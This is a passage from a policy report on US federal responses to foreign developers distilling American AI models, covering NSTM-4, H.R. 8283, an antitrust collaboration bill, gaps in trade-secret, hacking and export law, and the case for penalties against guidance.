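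It could also write its standard mainly for suppliers. A company that maintains controllers for 500 utilities can afford to study a standard, build the limits into its product and test each patch once for all of them. The utilities would only have to ask for a compliant product. This is the most realistic version of Harrigan's off-the-shelf standard, although it would take years to reach plants that seldom replace their equipment.

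Someone still has to visit those plants. CISA is the obvious source of help, but it has lost almost a third of its staff since President Trump returned to office, according to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, and the administration has announced plans to cut another 860. Gottheimer's pilot would make up for only part of that loss. Its $100 million, spread evenly over five years, comes to $20 million a year. If a travelling technician cost $150,000 a year and looked after 30 utilities, the annual budget would pay for 133 technicians and cover about 4,000 water systems, fewer than 3% of the total, leaving no money for the AI.

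## Other federal measures against distillation

The AI Cyber Defense Act would help American companies protect their models but would not punish the developers that copy them. Other federal measures would punish those developers or make it legally safer for American companies to work together against them. The White House set out its policy in April 2026. Congress was considering several bills, none of which had become law by early December.

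### The White House memorandum

Kratsios signed NSTM-4, a National Security and Technology Memorandum addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies, on 23 April. The memorandum made four commitments, which Just Security quotes. The administration would tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, including who was behind them and how they worked. It would also help the companies coordinate with one another, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

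A memorandum like this sets priorities for agencies under their existing powers. It can't create an offence, authorize spending that Congress hasn't funded, or require a private company to do anything. A later administration can drop it without Congress's approval.

The administration has since acted on some of the commitments. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. The September advisory gave companies names, methods and recommended defences. The administration has moved more slowly on accountability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the summer that "Entity List designations will be on the table", referring to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the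 government to make such designations in mid-November.

IAPS criticised the memo for not saying which legal powers the government would use against distillers. It also wanted the White House to deal with distillers' access to chips, both inside and outside China.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster while protecting those models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era directive.

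### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

H.R. 8283 is the most developed of the bills that would impose penalties. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced it on 15 April. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, after moving nearly all of the State Department's duties under the bill to the Commerce Department, as IAPS explains.

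The process would begin with the 180-day assessment, in which Commerce and the other export-policy agencies would identify distillers and the sellers of fraudulent accounts. They would also estimate the number of attempts over the previous two calendar years and identify any government bodies that had helped. A report to Congress would follow within 30 days, with annual updates for three years.

Just Security sees value in this step because the debate has relied mostly on disclosures by the companies that say they are victims. The public record doesn't show how much any particular Chinese developer depends on distillation, and an official answer would be useful even if no penalty followed. IAPS wants updates at least once a year for five years.

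Commerce would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and organisations that had carried out or directed attacks in the past year. Being listed would carry no penalty in itself. The department could not reveal an AI company's confidential information without the company's permission, so a developer might be listed without seeing the evidence. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports a proposal that Congress require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The summary could omit detection methods and still describe what the developer had done and when.

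The first real penalty is being added to the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to anyone on the list, and the government can adopt a policy of refusing nearly every application. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to add. H.R. 8283 would require this committee to vote on whether to add distillers and account sellers within 210 days of enactment. The vote would also cover any company at least half owned by a distiller or account seller.

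In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in April, the compulsory vote seems to apply only to attacks after the first assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would have 30 days to learn of a new attack, identify the attacker and vote. The six companies in the September advisory could avoid the vote by stopping before the assessment is complete. The sponsors may have intended to give them a reason to stop, and the committee could still list them under its existing powers. But if the sponsors want a vote on past campaigns, they need to change the wording.

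The heaviest penalty would be blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The President could freeze a distiller's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the distiller. Wilful violations of IEEPA sanctions carry up to 20 years in prison. This mainly threatens Americans who might do such business, such as a cloud company, since they are the ones American courts can reach.

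The President would not have to impose these sanctions. Just Security defends this discretion because it lets the President offer to withhold sanctions from a developer that stops copying. The discretion also means that the bill doesn't guarantee any penalty, only an assessment, a list and a vote.

The President and the Commerce Department could already do most of this. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the standard for the Entity List as "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that a company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. A November case suggests that meeting this standard takes little proof. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes a rule that added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of a "significant risk" that they would divert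 advanced chips. Commerce did not state in the rule that any of them had done so. It probably would not need H.R. 8283 to list Moonshot for distillation.

### The defence bill and H.R. 9363

The committee voted in April, and H.R. 8283 has been most likely to become law this year as part of the annual defence authorisation. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the whole Commerce version to a bill before the House Rules Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which contains his proposal, doesn't name that bill, but it was apparently the defence authorisation for 2027.

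It is unclear whether the House accepted the amendment. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares two versions of the defence bill as of mid-October, one passed by the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Even if the House did accept the amendment, it would still have to survive negotiations with the Senate. Hansen was still calling for Congress to pass H.R. 8283 in mid-November, so that bill had not become law by then.

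H.R. 9363 has less to do with distillation. The summary in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* describes work on AI risks and better coordination between government and industry, and doesn't mention copying. But the bill would matter to a distillation standard because the committee's substitute text would write an AI security centre at NIST into law. The Commerce Department chose to create CAISI, and could close it or give it other work. Staff at a centre with its own statute would be more likely to still be there when a standard first needed revising.

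### Sharing information without breaking antitrust law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each see only part of a distillation campaign, but because they are competitors, their lawyers worry that sharing information could raise antitrust problems. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Sharing details of suspicious accounts would probably be legal, but a lawyer would have to review the facts of each exchange, which could take longer than the attack.

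Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives reasons why this caution has persisted. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion, but the answer often takes months. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been conservative even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The forum also excludes SpaceXAI and every start-up.

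The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act is meant to solve this. Whitesides introduced the bill in July and Harrigan cosponsors it. Its other lead sponsors are Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representative Bob Latta. It would give companies sued under antitrust law an affirmative defence, so they could escape liability by proving that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed AI security risk. Distillation is on the list if China, Russia, Iran or North Korea is behind it and it seriously threatens national security. The other listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, threats to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI.

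Companies could share information about these risks and help one another respond. They could also agree to delay a model or limit who gets it, which could offer protection against distillation that no company could provide alone. If two developers finish equally capable models in the same month, and one restricts its model to trusted partners while the other sells to everyone, distillers will use the second. An agreement to hold both back would remove that option, but without a new law it could look like an illegal agreement to limit output.

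The sponsors included limits on this power. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing to a delay, and the department could ask a court to stop them. They would also need internal controls on how they used what they received. The one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts among the practices that would stay illegal. That should make it harder for large developers to call a small competitor a distiller and jointly refuse to serve it.

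A company would have to prove that it was responding to a covered risk, which could be difficult for distillation because coverage depends partly on the attacker's country. Attackers hide where they are from, and companies often need to share information to find out. The bill's good-faith requirement might protect a company that makes an honest mistake, but a cautious lawyer would want the text to say so.

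Congress used stronger wording for cybersecurity in December 2015, when it provided that sharing information about cyber threats "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC had declared in April 2014 that antitrust law should not stop such sharing, but companies remained uncertain, partly because the statement could not bind private plaintiffs or state courts. An article in Just Security recommends the same two steps for AI, an agency statement and then legislation, because the statement would be quicker. People who work with the Law Reform Institute wrote the article. The institute advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill, but the history in the article is a fair precedent.

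The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* lists endorsements from groups as different as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the America First Policy Institute. Google is the only large AI developer among the endorsers. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. It would complement the AI Cyber Defense Act because NIST could specify what a useful report on an attack contains, and this bill would make companies less afraid to send one.

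### Why existing law falls short

Suppose a developer in Beijing buys 500 accounts from a reseller in Vietnam, collects millions of Claude's answers and trains a model on them. Anthropic could invoke several kinds of law, but none would be likely to stop the developer.

Trade secret law protects information that has value because it is secret. A model's weights qualify, but the developer that distilled the model never obtained them, and Anthropic willingly sent the model's answers to customers. The federal statute also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Anthropic would reply that the developer lied to get access, and the statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. A court would still have to decide what the secret was. IAPS wants Congress to declare distillation attacks connected to trade secret theft, so that the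 President can use sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. According to Just Security, those sanctions would mostly duplicate the ones under IEEPA and have a weaker legal basis.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, fits the false accounts better. It punishes people who enter a computer system without authorisation or go into parts of it that are closed to them. However, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use a system doesn't exceed that authorisation by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who opened an account honestly and then broke the ban on training would probably be safe from prosecution. The Beijing developer has a weaker defence because its accounts were fraudulent from the start, but American prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in Beijing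 to court. 何 reports that the White House considers this law and the trade secret statute inadequate against large-scale distillation.

A simpler problem with contract law is that Anthropic's terms bind only the party that agreed to them, which may be an invented person or a reseller with no assets worth suing for. Anthropic can close the accounts, as it already does, but it has no contract with a second developer that downloads the distilled model and distils it again.

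American export controls restrict the chips that the Beijing developer wants for training, but they mainly cover things that cross a border. The Commerce Department has generally not treated letting a foreign customer use software over the internet as an export of that software, so putting the developer on the Entity List would not clearly bar anyone from selling it a model's answers. The department can also control a model directly, as it did in June when it restricted Fable and Anthropic's more powerful Mythos for 18 days. But Anthropic responded by disabling Fable for everyone, which is far too drastic a way to stop distillation.

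The controls on chips have gaps too. Chinese developers rent computing power in other countries, and some have carried their training data to data centres in South-East Asia. Companies put on the Entity List have, within weeks, set up new subsidiaries that the listing didn't cover. Commerce wrote a rule to extend restrictions automatically to companies at least half owned by a listed company, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

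### Penalties or guidance

The argument for penalties is that they could deter distillation that stays profitable despite defences. Just Security observes that within hours, new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned, and that developers that succeeded in distilling models faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. Suppose a skill is worth $100 million to a developer and the answers that teach it cost $1 million. Defences that raised the cost to $10 million would still leave a gain of $90 million. A $500 million penalty would cancel that expected gain if the developer thinks it has at least an 18% chance of receiving it.

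FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), IAPS and Hansen all favour penalties for broadly this reason. FDD Action, an advocacy group that takes a hard line on China, adds that distillation lets Chinese developers get round the chip controls. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS went further in May 2025 testimony, recommending that it be a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. That would cover some academic research as well as distillation by Chinese developers.

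Just Security proposes imposing penalties in stages. Commerce would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. An order under IEEPA would then bar American cloud companies from providing them with computing power for training, and would freeze the assets of the account sellers and of individual executives and engineers involved in the campaigns. The government would impose full blocking sanctions on the developers only if they continued the campaigns. At each stage, it would tell them what they had to do to have the penalties lifted.

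The case of Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, raises doubts about the first stage. Commerce put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named it as one of six companies they accused of distilling American models. Z.AI was listed for a different reason, so stopping distillation would not have got it off the list, but a listed developer can evidently still get the answers it wants from those models.

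Another worry is that China would retaliate, probably outside the AI industry, since American AI companies do little business there. It has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and the United States has almost no domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which are used in high-performance magnets. Just Security says the risk is real but that clear conditions for lifting each penalty would reduce it.

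American companies also use these developers' models. Uren (2026) notes in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* that the best open-weight models come from the same Chinese laboratories that run the distillation campaigns. After Bessent's remark about the Entity List, 76 technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Uren concludes that punishing the laboratories could help American frontier developers but would probably hurt the wider economy. He prefers information sharing, tighter chip controls and talks with Chinese regulators about the release of models with dangerous hacking skills.

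The harm to American users would depend on which penalty the government chose. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, so a business that had downloaded Kimi K3 could generally keep running it. Cloud companies and model platforms with ties to Moonshot would have more checking to do. Blocking sanctions would be much more disruptive because they forbid nearly all dealings, including payments, hosting and licences. IEEPA might still protect people who only downloaded published weights, because it bars the President from restricting the exchange of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether it covers model weights.

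The case for penalties has also changed since the spring, when supporters could say that private defences had plainly failed. Anthropic has since reported that its new methods greatly reduced the material that distillers collect. In November, the Commerce Department introduced a new chip rule, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers under pressure from both the American government and American AI companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects the gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That forecast assumes a complete cutoff, but it suggests that restricting chips could slow Moonshot more than naming it on a public list.

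Penalties also need firmer evidence than guidance does, because the government has to identify a developer with enough confidence to risk a dispute with China. It makes sense to write the guidance now and to use penalties first against account sellers, whose business is fraud and whose removal would do almost no harm to American users. Blocking the developers themselves should wait until the government has published better evidence than it did in September.

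The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Who acts | On whom | Means | Force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST | American AI companies and infrastructure operators | Standards and a roundtable | Voluntary for companies | Introduced in the House |
| NSTM-4 | White House and federal agencies | Agencies, which then work with AI companies | Information, best practices, diplomacy | Policy only | In effect since April |
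| H.R. 8283 | Commerce and the President | Foreign distillers and account sellers | Assessment, public list, Entity List vote, sanctions | Assessment, list and vote compulsory; sanctions optional | Approved in committee, 43–0; not law |
| Collaboration Act | AI companies, with Justice Department oversight | One another | Antitrust defence for sharing information and delaying models | Optional for companies | Introduced in both chambers |
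| H.R. 9363 | NIST | Developers that choose to take part | A permanent AI security centre | No regulatory power | House bill |
| Entity List | Commerce and other departments | Named foreign companies | Export licences, usually refused | Binding on exporters | In use, apparently not yet for distillation |
| IEEPA sanctions | The President | Named foreign people and companies | Frozen property and a ban on dealings | Binding on Americans | Available, apparently unused for distillation |
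| Chip export controls | Commerce | Buyers and users of advanced chips | Export licences | Binding on exporters | Tightened in November |
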